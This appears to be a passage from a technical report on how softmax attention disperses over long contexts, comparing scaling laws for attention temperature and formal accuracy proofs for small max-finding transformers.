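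For n = 100,000 and σ = 1, the top token needs a score of 12.0 to get half the attention, while the highest-scoring competitor is at about 4.8, a gap of about 7.2. To get 99% of the attention, the top token's score must be another 4.6 higher.

The estimate σ√(2 log n) is somewhat too high at finite lengths. With 100,000 competitors, the median top score is 4.35σ. The next table gives the lead from the formula, the lead based on the median top score, and the leak when the winner leads its best rival by exactly 5 (own arithmetic).

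| Spread of scores, σ | Lead for half the attention, by the formula | Lead with the median top rival | Leak at a lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 98.9% |
| 1 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 93.5% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 45% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 11% |

The lead over the runner-up is the same in every row of the last column, but the leak ranges from 11% to nearly all of the attention. When the scores are widely spread, the runner-up scores far above most other competitors, so a winner that leads it by 5 leads most of the others by much more. If the scores are close together, nearly all 100,000 competitors are almost as close to the winner as the runner-up is.

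*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* applies extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random draws, to the same set-up. Suppose the relevant token never scores above γ, and the model always answers wrongly when that token gets less than half the attention. Accuracy is then at most Φ(γ/σ)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below x. If γ stays fixed, this bound falls to zero as n grows. To keep it from doing so, γ must grow like σ√(2 log n).

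This condition is necessary but far from sufficient, because the proof compares the relevant token only with the highest-scoring distractor. For n = 100,000 and σ = 1, the theorem no longer rules out 90% accuracy once γ reaches 4.74, but the relevant token needs a score of about 12.0 to receive half the attention (own arithmetic). With σ fixed, the score needed for half the attention grows like log n rather than √(log n). The paper mentions the growing softmax denominator as a separate, cumulative cause of failure.

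Raising β, which multiplies all scores, helps a winner that outscores every competitor. A winner with a score of 6 among 100,000 competitors whose scores have standard deviation σ = 1 gets only 0.2% of the attention. Multiplying all scores by 2.4 gives it half. If the winner's score keeps pace with the best competitor's as the context grows, the β needed for half the attention grows like √(log n)/σ. If a competitor scores higher than the winner, no β gives the winner half (own arithmetic).

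### Three growth laws for β

Other analyses and methods use different growth rates for β. Most have the form (log n)^ξ, and published values of the exponent ξ include 1/2, 1 and 2.

The value 1/2 comes from Gaussian scores. Giorlandino and Goldt propose making the spread of the initial scores proportional to √(log n), because attention then freezes at the same constant of proportionality for every length. They are concerned with whether a network can start training. A 60-layer model failed to train when it began with frozen attention, and also when it began with diffuse attention and weak residual connections.

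The value 1 comes from fixed gaps. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies tokens that are all equally similar to one another. Each token scores 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, and β = γ·log n multiplies these scores. The gap is then γ(1−ρ)·log n, so the formula for competitors at one gap puts the turning point at γ = 1/(1−ρ). When γ is below this value, every weight is close to 1/n and all tokens move towards a common direction in one step. When γ is above it, each token attends almost entirely to itself, so it takes almost nothing from the context. With ρ = 0.5, the turning point is γ = 2 at every length.

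Chen and colleagues also let the similarities vary between two limits, ρ₁ and ρ₂. Tokens still draw together when γ is below 1/(1−ρ₁) and attend only to themselves when γ is above 1/(1−ρ₂). For similarities between 0.2 and 0.6, these thresholds are 1.25 and 2.5 (own arithmetic), so the model determines the growth rate, but the constant only to within a factor of two.

β can grow more slowly when scores are Gaussian because the typical competitor's gap below the top score also grows with n. Suppressing n competitors requires β times the score gap to be of order log n. If the gap is fixed, β must grow like log n. With Gaussian scores, the top score rises above the average by σ√(2 log n), so the typical gap grows like √(log n), and β needs to grow only like √(log n).

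The value 2 comes from YaRN, a method for extending a model's context window. It multiplies both queries and keys by 1 + 0.1·log(n/n_train), where n_train is the training length. Scores are products of queries and keys, so they grow by the square of this factor. Hayase and Karakida explain that this square is of order (log n)² for very long texts. Two other methods use log n. Qwen models multiply scores by log n/log n_train beyond the training length, and SSMax multiplies them by log n and a constant that each head learns.

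Chen and colleagues say their result justifies both YaRN and Qwen. But in their model, a factor that grows as (log n)² eventually exceeds the turning point, and each token would then attend only to itself. The rules differ less at practical lengths than their exponents suggest. The next table gives the factor by which each rule multiplies the scores of a model trained on 8,192 tokens (calculated for this report).

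| Rule | At 32,768 tokens | At 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| √(log n), relative to training length | 1.07 | 1.24 |
| log n, relative to training length | 1.15 | 1.54 |
| YaRN's formula | 1.30 | 2.21 |
| (log n)², relative to training length | 1.33 | 2.37 |

### Counting competitors by their gap

Hayase and Karakida reconcile the three laws by deriving the critical β from the scores. For any list of scores with a single highest score, let N(t) be the number of keys whose scores are within t of the highest, including the top key itself. N(t) is 1 at t = 0 and rises to the total number of keys as t increases.

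The softmax denominator depends only on this function. A key with gap g contributes exp(−βg), which equals β times the integral of exp(−βt) from g to infinity. Adding up these integrals counts each key at every t beyond its gap, which gives

1 + S = β · ∫ exp(−βt)·N(t) dt, with t from 0 to infinity

where S is again the odds of the leak. As t increases, exp(−βt) shrinks and N(t) grows, so the size of the integral depends on which changes faster. To compare the two, Hayase and Karakida use the quantity from their test for ties:

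Λ = the largest value of log N(t)/t over all t > 0

Equivalently, Λ is the smallest rate for which N(t) never exceeds exp(Λt).

If β is larger than Λ, replacing N(t) with exp(Λt) in the integral gives 1 + S ≤ β/(β − Λ). Rearranging this gives a simple limit on the leak (own arithmetic):

λ ≤ Λ/β

Setting β to 10Λ therefore keeps the leak below 10% for any list of scores without a tie at the top. This bound is often loose. For example, with 100,000 keys, if all the others score below the top-scoring key by the same gap, the leak is only 0.001% at β = 2Λ.

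Let t* be the gap at which log N(t)/t is largest, and suppose β is much smaller than Λ. Each of the N(t*) keys within that gap contributes at least exp(−βt*) to 1 + S, so 1 + S is at least N(t*) to the power 1 − β/Λ. If N(t*) is large, the top key's weight is therefore tiny. If N(t*) is small, the leading scores are so close that softmax gives the top two keys almost equal weights. In both cases, the difference between the two largest weights vanishes as β/Λ approaches zero. As β/Λ grows without bound, the top key's weight approaches 1.

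The published laws correspond to different counting functions N(t). When all competitors have the same gap Δ, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = Δ, so Λ = log n/Δ. This grows like log n if Δ is fixed, but can follow any power of log n if Δ changes with the context length. For independent Gaussian scores, log N(t) rises at a rate of about √(2 log n)/σ at first and then more slowly, so Λ is of order √(2 log n)/σ, which is the boundary of the random energy model (own arithmetic).

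Their two-level example combines a group of close keys with a distant crowd. The winner and its close competitors make up m keys, the close competitors have gap δ, and all other keys have the larger gap τ. Then

Λ = the larger of log(m)/δ and log(n)/τ

with n here counting all keys. Suppose the close group has 10 keys with δ = 0.5, and the full list has 100,000 keys with τ = 5. The close group gives 4.61 and the distant crowd 2.30, so Λ is 4.61 (own arithmetic).

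| β | Leak to the nine close keys | Leak to the distant keys | Total leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 2.30 | 58.7% | 20.6% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 1.0% | 67.1% |
| 4.61 | 47.4% | almost 0 | 47.4% |
| 9.21 | 8.3% | almost 0 | 8.3% |

Between 2.30 and 4.61, softmax has suppressed most of the distant crowd but has not yet separated the winner from its close competitors.

One key begins to stand out when β is on the scale of Λ. Hayase and Karakida recommend that β grow at the same rate as Λ, to avoid both near-equal top weights and attention to a single key. But if a head is meant to pick one winner, attention to a single key is the goal, and keeping the leak small takes a β well above Λ.

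### Fitted exponents in two trained models

Hayase and Karakida tested the theory by estimating ξ in two independent ways. They calculated Λ for lists of scores at several context lengths and fitted the exponent of its growth with length. They also looked for the growth rate of β that worked best.

For Qwen-7B-Chat, they multiplied the scores by (log n/log 8,192)^ξ beyond the training length and found the ξ that gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. For the 124-million-parameter GPT model, they trained a separate β for each position and fitted a power of log n to the learned values.

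| Model and text | Setting | Best or learned exponent for β | Exponent fitted to Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, books | 16,384-token window | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| Qwen, books | 32,768-token window | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| Qwen, scientific papers | 16,384-token window | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| Qwen, scientific papers | 32,768-token window | 2.0 | 1.74 |
| GPT, SlimPajama | 25,000 training steps | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| GPT, SlimPajama | 100,000 training steps | 0.35 | 0.52 |
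| GPT, OpenWebText | 25,000 training steps | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT, OpenWebText | 100,000 training steps | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The two estimates differ by at most 0.27 and fall on the same side of 1 in every row. This is good evidence that no single exponent suits both models and that the scores carry information about which exponent suits each, though the exact values of the exponents are less certain.

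One reason is the narrow range of lengths. In the 32,768-token window, Hayase and Karakida measured scores at lengths from 8,192 to 32,768, over which log n grows by only 15%. An exponent of 1.76 means Λ rose by about 29% over that range, while an exponent of 1 would mean 15% (own arithmetic). The fits also depend on the minimum length. In a version that uses every position, raising that minimum from 64 to 200 tokens raised the learned exponent from 0.38 to 0.48 on SlimPajama and from 0.47 to 0.62 on OpenWebText after 100,000 steps.

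The Qwen trend cannot continue in the same form indefinitely. As the context grows, the gap that determines Λ shrinks, which raises Λ. Fewer keys lie within that gap, which offsets part of the rise, but that number cannot drop below two, so it must eventually stop falling. The estimates for Λ come from only four books and five papers, and the perplexity search used exponents in steps of 0.5. The theory takes the scores as given, so it cannot predict Λ from a model's architecture, training or text.

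A more direct test used values of β that were multiples of each list's own Λ. Across about 45,000 Qwen score lists, the top key's median weight rose smoothly as the multiple increased.

| β as a multiple of Λ | Median weight on the top key |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 15–20% |
| 1 | 40–45% |
| 1.5 | 62–64% |
| 4 | about 96% |

Λ therefore marks the middle of a gradual change. For the list that Hayase and Karakida chose to represent Qwen on books at 32,768 tokens, Λ is 4.22. Using the scores as measured corresponds to β = 1, about a quarter of that Λ (own arithmetic).

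### The largest weight when keys surround the query

β can also have to grow much faster than any power of log n. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, place n independent random keys on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, around a fixed query that also lies on the sphere. A key's score is its dot product with the query, which cannot exceed 1. As the context grows, more keys land close to the query, and the top scores crowd together just below that limit.

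The critical β follows from counting the keys close enough to the query to receive significant weight. A key at distance r from the query scores about r²/2 below the maximum, so keys within a distance of about 1/√β have comparable weights. The sphere's surface has d − 1 dimensions, so the number of keys in that region is proportional to n·β^(−(d−1)/2). This number stays constant when β grows like n^(2/(d−1)).

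If β grows more slowly than the critical rate, every weight tends to zero, and if it grows faster, the nearest key's weight tends to 1. At the critical rate, a few of the nearest keys keep sizeable weights, and the largest weight varies randomly between contexts, however long they are. A formula based only on n therefore cannot predict the largest weight for a particular text, even in this simple model.

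The exponent shrinks quickly as the dimension grows. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, β must grow in proportion to n. For heads whose vectors have 64 entries, a fourfold longer context requires only a 4.5% larger β, less than the 7% increase under the √(log n) rule starting from 8,192 tokens. If the keys lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions, the surface's dimension sets the exponent. On a ten-dimensional surface, a fourfold longer context requires a β about 32% larger (own arithmetic).

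A large leak does little harm in this model. On the three-dimensional sphere with 100,000 keys and β = 100, the nearest key gets only about 0.2% of the attention. But the keys that share the rest are also close to the query, so if each key serves as its own value, the output is about 0.99 times the query vector (own arithmetic). Bruno and colleagues prove that as β grows without bound, the output approaches the value of a key located exactly at the query, even if β grows too slowly for any key to stand out.

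Bruno and colleagues also attribute the different growth laws to different arrangements of competing scores. Their theorems and the gap-counting results both imply that context length alone cannot determine the right β.

### Competitors that resemble one another

Tokens in a text are not independent draws. A word can occur many times, passages can repeat the same facts, and a query that matches one sentence may partly match the neighbouring sentences. These dependencies affect the leak in different ways.

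Adding the same constant to every score does not change the softmax output, and Giorlandino and Goldt's formula for the freezing boundary accounts for this. If the token vectors have standard length and an average similarity of p, only a fraction 1 − p of the variance separates one key from another. With p = 0.5, the scores must spread about 41% more widely before freezing sets in (my calculation).

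Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, studies distractors that form equal-sized clusters, with correlated scores within each cluster. Each score is the sum of a random part shared by its cluster and a random part of its own. The correlation ρ is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. The number and size of the clusters both grow with the model's dimension, and the spread of the scores grows like √(log n).

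Raising ρ while keeping the number of tokens fixed lowers the expected logarithm of the distractors' total weight. Correlated scores rise and fall together, so they have fewer independent chances to produce an extreme value. Adding copies of existing tokens has the opposite effect, because each copy adds another positive term to the softmax denominator. Park warns that confusing higher correlation with added copies can lead to the wrong remedy for redundant text.

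For example, freezing sets in at σ = 5.26 for a million distractors with independent scores. If the distractors instead form 1,000 clusters of 1,000, with ρ = 0.8, freezing happens in two stages. Above σ = 4.16, a few clusters hold most of the distractors' weight, but many tokens in each cluster still share it. A few tokens hold most of the weight only above σ = 8.31. I calculated these thresholds from Park's limiting formulas.

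Dividing each token's weight by the size of its cluster removes the advantage of large clusters but leaves the most extreme scores within each cluster. Averaging the scores within a cluster before softmax also removes most of the variation within clusters. The next table gives the lowest score at which a single relevant token can win in the same example, with the best possible β for each method (my calculations from Park's formulas).

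| Distractors and method | Lowest winning score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Independent distractors, ordinary softmax | 5.26 |
| Clusters, ordinary softmax | 4.99 |
| Clusters, weights divided by cluster size | 3.72 |
| Clusters, scores averaged before softmax | 3.32 |

These methods require knowing which tokens belong together, and Park's model assumes this is known. Averaging can also discard useful evidence. In a retrieval test with embeddings of natural sentences, averaging helped when the relevant item stood alone but could hurt when a relevant group contained several matching items.

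In Alemanno (2026), in *Attention over noisy examples*, the winner is itself a group. The keys are noisy copies of K hidden patterns, and the query is a new noisy copy of one of them. All copies of the right pattern have a common score advantage, a, while each wrong pattern's copies have a common random shift with standard deviation v. In the diffuse regime, the odds of attention leaking to the wrong patterns are about

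(K − 1)·exp(v²/2 − a)

This is the planted-winner formula with groups in place of single tokens. The number of copies per pattern cancels because it is the same for every pattern.

Within the right group, a moderate β spreads the weight over many copies, and averaging them recovers the hidden pattern. Once the spread of scores within the group exceeds √(2 log M), where M is the number of copies, attention freezes on the nearest copy and reproduces its noise. On the real images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, however, the best accuracy came at a β beyond the freezing point, so structured data can depart from the independent model.

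### Where independence fails for real text

When scores are independent, the competitors' total weight and their highest score both depend on n, the number of competitors. With exact repeats, the total weight still depends on n, but the highest score depends on the number of different tokens. Suppose 100,000 competitors consist of 10,000 different tokens, each repeated ten times, with σ = 1 and equal scores for equal tokens. Their total weight is still about n·exp(σ²/2), so the winner still needs a score of 12.0 to get half the attention. But the highest competing score now comes from only 10,000 draws and falls from about 4.8 to 4.3, so the winner's required lead rises from 7.2 to 7.7 (own arithmetic).

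Bruno and colleagues show that their growth rate still holds when the keys are weakly dependent, as long as near-matches to the query do not cluster. Text that repeats a phrase or discusses the same subject for several paragraphs can easily break this condition.

Chen and colleagues object that Gaussian models ignore how attention depends on position, since trained heads often favour a few preceding tokens. The Gaussian law of √(log n), in which log n has an exponent of 1/2, also fits Qwen poorly, since its fitted exponents were between 1.7 and 2.4. The smaller GPT model's exponents were closer to 1/2, but this does not show that its scores were independent or Gaussian, because they came from a trained network.

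## Proofs about trained max-finding heads and their worst-case inputs

In a small enough network, we can compute every score a head can give from its weights, so we don't have to assume how the scores are distributed. Gross and colleagues used this approach to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of each of their 151 max-finding transformers.

Each model has a single attention head, with no feed-forward layer or normalisation, and gives its answer at the last position. Each list contains four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Each training run used 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the possible lists. On average, the models answer correctly on 99.92% of all possible lists.

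### What the trained heads do

A number's score hardly depends on which number comes last in the list. The score rises by an average of 1.236 per unit, and at that slope each number gets about 3.44 times the weight of the number one smaller. Position changes a score by only 0.31 on average, and removing this effect moved average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

The output-value circuit copies the number the head attends to. Full attention to a number raises its output logit above the others by 21.7 on average, but the closest wrong logit is typically only about 7 lower. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but lists with no number above 6 make up only 0.014% of the total (own arithmetic).

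The last number's vector also reaches the output through a direct path that bypasses the head. This path's contributions are small, about 2.5 in size. They slightly favour larger numbers and, more weakly, the last number in the list.

### One maximum against copies of one rival

These averages are enough to estimate how the head handles a difficult list. The lists in the next table each have a single maximum, M, and different lower numbers. The last column is the difference in weight multiplied by 21.7 (own arithmetic).

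| Other numbers in the list | Weight on M | Weight on M−1 | M's lead in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| M−1, M−2, M−3 | 71.5% | 20.8% | 11.0 |
| Three copies of M−1 | 53.4% | 46.6% | 1.5 |
| Four copies of M−1 | 46.3% | 53.7% | −1.6 |

At the average slope of 1.236, the right answer stays barely ahead of three copies of the next number down. A fourth copy, in a list of five, would put the wrong answer ahead. This follows from the log c rule for repeated competitors, which requires a slope above log 3, or 1.10, for three copies and above log 4, or 1.39, for four.

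The table ignores position and the direct path, and either could determine the answer in a case this close. If position lowered the maximum's score by 0.31 relative to the other three numbers, the maximum's weight would fall to 45.7% and the head would favour M−1. The lead is also closer to 0.5 than to 1.5 if M−1 is the wrong answer whose logit is only 7 behind (own arithmetic).

Lists with one maximum and three copies of the next number down are too rare to affect accuracy much. Only 252 of the 16.8 million lists have this form, and a training run would include about six of them. The average model gets about 13,400 lists wrong, so most of its errors must be on other lists (own arithmetic).

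### Why lists with three distinct numbers are enough

To guarantee an accuracy without running the model on all 16.8 million lists, Gross and colleagues prove that the hardest lists contain at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. Once the maximum, where it appears and the last number are fixed, the remaining places can hold any smaller numbers, and the hardest way to fill them is with copies of a single number.

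A short version of the argument goes as follows (own derivation, leaving position aside):

1. Pick a wrong answer, w. Let d_t be the amount by which full attention to number t would raise w's output logit above the maximum's. For the maximum itself, d_t is normally negative.
2. The head's total preference for w is the average of the d_t, weighted by attention. The direct path adds a constant, which can be included in every d_t because the weights sum to one.
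3. Softmax divides everything by the same positive total, and this cannot change the sign. The wrong answer therefore beats the maximum exactly when the sum of exp(s_t)·d_t over the list is positive, where s_t is the score of number t.
4. Each number's term in that sum is the same whatever else the list contains. If two free places hold different numbers, replacing the one with the smaller term by a copy of the other can only raise the sum.
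5. Repeating the replacement fills every free place with one number. If the original list gave the wrong answer, so does this one.

A model that is right on all the lists with copies is therefore right on all the mixtures too. The published theorem covers the size of the wrong answer's lead as well as its sign. If two free places hold x and y, the lead lies between its value when both hold x and its value when both hold y. Gross and colleagues call this a form of convexity.

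The term exp(s_t)·d_t multiplies a number's unnormalised attention weight by how strongly it favours a wrong answer. With scores measured relative to the maximum's, the maximum contributes about −21.7 and each copy of the next number down contributes about +6.3, so it takes four copies (25.2) to outweigh the maximum, as three add up to only 18.9. A number ten below the maximum could favour some wrong answer by 43 and still contribute only about 0.0002, because it gets so little weight (own arithmetic). A bound that assumed all the attention goes to the most harmful number would give a guarantee of 0%, since the maximum would then get no attention.

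To account for position, the researchers check two orders for each choice of numbers, one with the copies in the most favoured available positions and one with them in the least favoured. They add the worst-case effect of position on the values separately.

The reduced lists give about 179,000 cases to check, before counting the two orders. For lists of 20 numbers, there are about 1.6 million cases to check, compared with 10³⁶ possible lists (own arithmetic).

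The next step converts these results into a count of ordinary lists. Suppose the maximum is 50, the last number is 20, and two places are free, each of which can hold any of 50 smaller numbers. If the model passes the test for 48 of those numbers, with each one tested by putting a copy in both places, it must be right on all 48² = 2,304 ways of filling the places with those 48 numbers. The proof counts the other 196 as wrong, although the model may get many of them right.

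### The certified accuracies

The method just described is called the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. Gross and colleagues compare it with running the model on every list and with 100 shorter proofs, which avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
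|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic proof | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Shorter proof | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Shorter proof with simplified scores | 67.5% | 4 million |
| Shorter proof with the cheapest treatment of the scores | 31.6% | 2 million |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less compute than running the model on every list, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Going from the cubic proof to the shorter ones saves much less compute and lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. A guarantee of 70% means that the model is right on at least 70% of lists, and it may be right on more.

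The researchers trained another 604 models on longer lists or more possible numbers. Running a model on every list of 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, while the cubic proof took under two minutes. The researchers therefore estimated these models' accuracy by sampling.

| List length | Possible numbers | Estimated accuracy | Cubic proof | Shorter proof |
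|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 99.9% | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 99.9% | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 99.7% | 88.2% | 62.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% |

The guarantee falls with length partly because of how the proof counts lists. Excluding two numbers out of 50 discards 8% of the lists when there are two free places, but 52% when there are 18 (own arithmetic).

These figures also allow an indirect estimate of the slopes in the models trained on 20 numbers. Suppose those slopes were still 1.236 and the head copied every number equally strongly. Eighteen copies of either of the next two numbers down would then outweigh a single maximum, and the cubic proof could certify at most about 58% of lists. If only the next number down caused failures, but did so for every maximum, the limit would be about 78%. The actual guarantee of 88.4% is higher than both, so for many maxima the score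 probably rises by roughly log 18, or 2.9, from the next number down, unless the copying circuit copies larger numbers strongly enough to make up the difference (own arithmetic). Accuracy on random lists could not show this, because a head with a slope of 1.236 would also get nearly all of them right.

### Adding up worst cases

The guarantees become loose when a proof adds up several worst cases that cannot occur together.

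The shorter proofs assign one worst-case value to all numbers sufficiently far below the maximum. Full attention to the maximum typically puts its logit at least 7 ahead, while full attention to a smaller number can typically put some wrong logit about 43 ahead. If the proof must assume the worst for all leaked attention, the leak has to stay below 7/(7+43), or 14%. With three competitors at the same score gap, this requires a gap of 2.9, so every other number in the list must be at least 3 below the maximum. The proof counts lists with a closer competitor as failures, so it loses about 12% of all lists (own arithmetic). The remaining loss comes from the position effects and the direct path, whose worst cases the proof also adds.

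Two terms can also depend on the same number in opposite ways. Suppose one term is 10 and the other is −10 for some maxima, with the signs reversed for the rest. Their sum is always zero, but adding their separate minimums gives −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average part of one term into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

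The biggest losses come from multiplying matrices. The scores are the product of four learned matrices: the token vectors on the query side, the query matrix, the key matrix and the token vectors on the key side. Nearly all of this product is explained by one simple pattern, in which larger numbers score higher whatever the last number is. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. Once the simple patterns are removed from each matrix, the proof needs a limit on how far the remainder could change the gap between two numbers' scores, preferably without multiplying the matrices together.

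The next table gives the limits for one of the models. Its scores include the division by √32. The last column is this report's own calculation, which uses the average slope of 1.236 to convert each published limit into a difference between numbers.

| How the remainder is bounded | Largest change in a gap | Equivalent difference between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 0.33 | 0.3 |
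| Largest singular value of the product | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 7.6 | 6 |
| Row differences, one matrix at a time | 17 | 14 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 483 | 391 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Like the largest singular value, it correctly bounds how much a single matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying these bounds assumes that every matrix most stretches the direction that the previous one stretched most, which does not happen here. The resulting error bound is equivalent to a difference of 391 between numbers, which is useless because the numbers only go up to 63.

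The treatment of the scores that takes the least compute uses the row differences. If a gap could be 17 smaller than it appears, the proof can rely only on lists in which every other number either equals the maximum or is at least 17 below it. About 32% of lists meet this condition (own arithmetic), close to the certified 31.6%. The agreement is partly luck, since the same calculation predicts 88% for the proof that reaches 70.2%.

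Bounding the direct path with singular values alone lowers the guarantee even further, to 0.00034%, or about 57 of 16.8 million lists (own arithmetic), probably those that repeat one number four times. The direct path has almost no effect on the model's answers, but its worst-case bound is so large that the proof covers almost no lists.

Describing a model more accurately does help prove higher guarantees. Among proofs of the same length that treat the scores as a single pattern, the guarantees tended to be higher for models whose scores were closer to that pattern. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network. If so, finding a more detailed mechanism would not remove the problem.

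### Counting bad lists by probability

The cubic proof discards a number from the free places if many copies of it would cause an error. This is needlessly strict for long random lists, which rarely contain many copies of the same number. A probabilistic argument can instead directly bound the share of lists that cause errors.

For a fixed maximum and wrong answer, let Z be the sum of the terms exp(s_t)·d_t over the list. The list is bad if Z is positive. For any λ above zero, exp(λZ) is then greater than 1, and it is never negative, so

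probability that Z > 0 ≤ average of exp(λZ)

This is a Chernoff bound. If the other numbers are independent draws, the average on the right is a product with one factor for each place in the list. Each factor is an average over the possible numbers, so there is no need to enumerate the lists. The last steps are to choose the λ that gives the lowest bound and to sum the bounds over all wrong answers and maxima, weighted by how often each maximum occurs. In a real model, the terms must also account for position.

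In one example, each list of 20 contains 63 once and 19 random draws from 0 to 62, the slope is 1.236, and the head copies every number equally strongly. The head is wrong when 62 appears four or more times, which happens in 0.02% of these lists. The Chernoff bound limits the failures to 0.4%, and the other wrong answers add practically nothing. The cubic method would certify only about 56% of them, because 18 copies of either 62 or 61 would outweigh the 63 (own arithmetic).

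This result holds only for the assumed distribution. Someone trying to make the head fail could supply nineteen 62s followed by a 63 every time. The cubic proof also gives an average over random lists, but it identifies groups of lists on which the model is always right. Its counts can therefore be reweighted for any other distribution, although the guarantee may be weak if that distribution gives more weight to groups the proof could not certify.

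Another option is to estimate accuracy from the weights without a guarantee. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also funded the work on max-finding transformers, concerns models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. It calls such an estimate "mechanistic" if it is derived from the model's structure instead of generalised from sampled examples. A crude estimate for a model that chooses among ten numbers would be 10%. Better estimates can be judged by how small their error is for the computation they take. The centre does not require the estimate to hold in the worst case, so errors of opposite sign can cancel, which proofs built from separate worst cases do not allow. Gross and colleagues suggest a similar change to avoid the build-up of errors.

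### From toy weights to large models

The max-finding proofs use weights from ordinary training. They show that a trained head can follow the simple description "attend to larger numbers and copy them" closely enough for a useful guarantee, even after accounting for all of its leaked attention. The form of the worst-case list also depends very little on the task. Gross and colleagues say their convexity theorems apply much more generally to tasks in which a model must retrieve one element of its input.

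The argument requires each token's score and value to stay the same when other tokens change, which is true in the first layer of a transformer. In later layers, a token's vector contains information from the tokens before it, so replacing one token can change the scores and values of many others. The hardest input for a head in layer 20 of a language model may therefore be very different from one maximum among copies of a single other token.

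The proofs also don't establish what gaps a language model's heads have. The slope of 1.236 is for models trained on lists of four numbers, and the guarantees for lists of 20 point to a different value. The training data, list length and matrices together determine the slope, so it has to be measured separately in each model.

Larger networks also have feed-forward layers and normalisation, which these models lack. Even for these models, the researchers found no efficient way to bound the copying circuit without multiplying out its matrices. Their calculations use 32-bit numbers, while the theorems concern exact ones, and they leave accounting for the difference to future work.

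Computation is a further obstacle, because the cubic proof's running time grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the context length. For a one-layer model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, the proof would take on the order of 10²¹ steps (own arithmetic), not counting any second layer.

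## Controlled experiments at lengths beyond training

An attention head can fail on a long input in two ways. The right key can still have the highest score but get too little weight (a loss of sharpness), or another key can score higher (a wrong ranking). Multiplying all the scores by a larger β can repair a loss of sharpness but does not change the order of the scores. Accuracy falls in both cases, so only some experiments can distinguish the two.

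### Finding the largest item in a growing set

Veličković and colleagues designed their max-retrieval task so that a single attention head does all the selecting. Each item in a set has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes. The network must predict the class of the item with the highest priority. Small feed-forward networks process the items before the attention head and convert its output into an answer. They trained the network for 100,000 steps on sets of 5 to 16 items, with a penalty on large parameters.

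Plots of the head's weights for 32 random sets show the weight spreading over more and more items as the sets repeatedly doubled in size. Accuracy also fell, almost to the 10% expected from guessing. The table shows averages over ten training runs, alongside results for a correction called adaptive temperature.

| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature | p-value of the difference |
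|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 0.002 |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% | 0.0002 |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% | 0.0001 |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% | 0.02 |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% | 0.004 |

Larger sets are harder because they contain more competitors and because the top two priorities are closer together. The average difference between those two roughly halves each time the set doubles, falling from 1/17 with 16 items to 1/4,097 with 4,096. If the head's scores rise in proportion to priority, the odds of the leak grow roughly in proportion to n. Keeping the leak steady then requires β to grow roughly in proportion to n, much faster than log n (own arithmetic).

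Small differences also make wrong rankings more likely. Suppose the head scores one class slightly too high, as if its items had 0.001 more priority. The two highest-priority items differ by less than 0.001 in 1.6% of sets of 16, 64% of sets of 1,024 and 98% of sets of 4,096 (own arithmetic). This error would barely show up in training, and raising β would not remove it, because β magnifies the error and the real difference equally.

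### Adaptive temperature

Adaptive temperature, which sharpens a trained head when its attention is too spread out, first computes the ordinary weights and their entropy H, which is zero when one key has all the weight and log K when K keys share it equally. If H is at most 0.5, the weights stay as they are. Otherwise the method recomputes softmax with

β = −1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴

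but never with a β below 1. With these coefficients, β peaks at about 2.4. It falls back to 1 when the entropy approaches 6, about the entropy of an even split among 400 keys, so the rule gives no help to the most dispersed heads (own arithmetic).

Veličković and colleagues fitted this curve only to inputs on which the largest item did not have the highest score. When the largest item does have the highest score, the best temperature is zero, which would make the target for β infinite. For each input they kept, they tried temperatures from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and recorded the one that gave the largest item the most weight.

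Some sharpening can help even when a wrong key scores highest. As β rises, a key gains weight as long as its score is above the attention-weighted average score. For example, if the right key scores 5, one wrong key scores 5.5 and 100 others score 0, the right key gets 30.1% of the weight at β = 1 and 32.7% at β = 1.25, but only 0.7% at β = 10 (own arithmetic).

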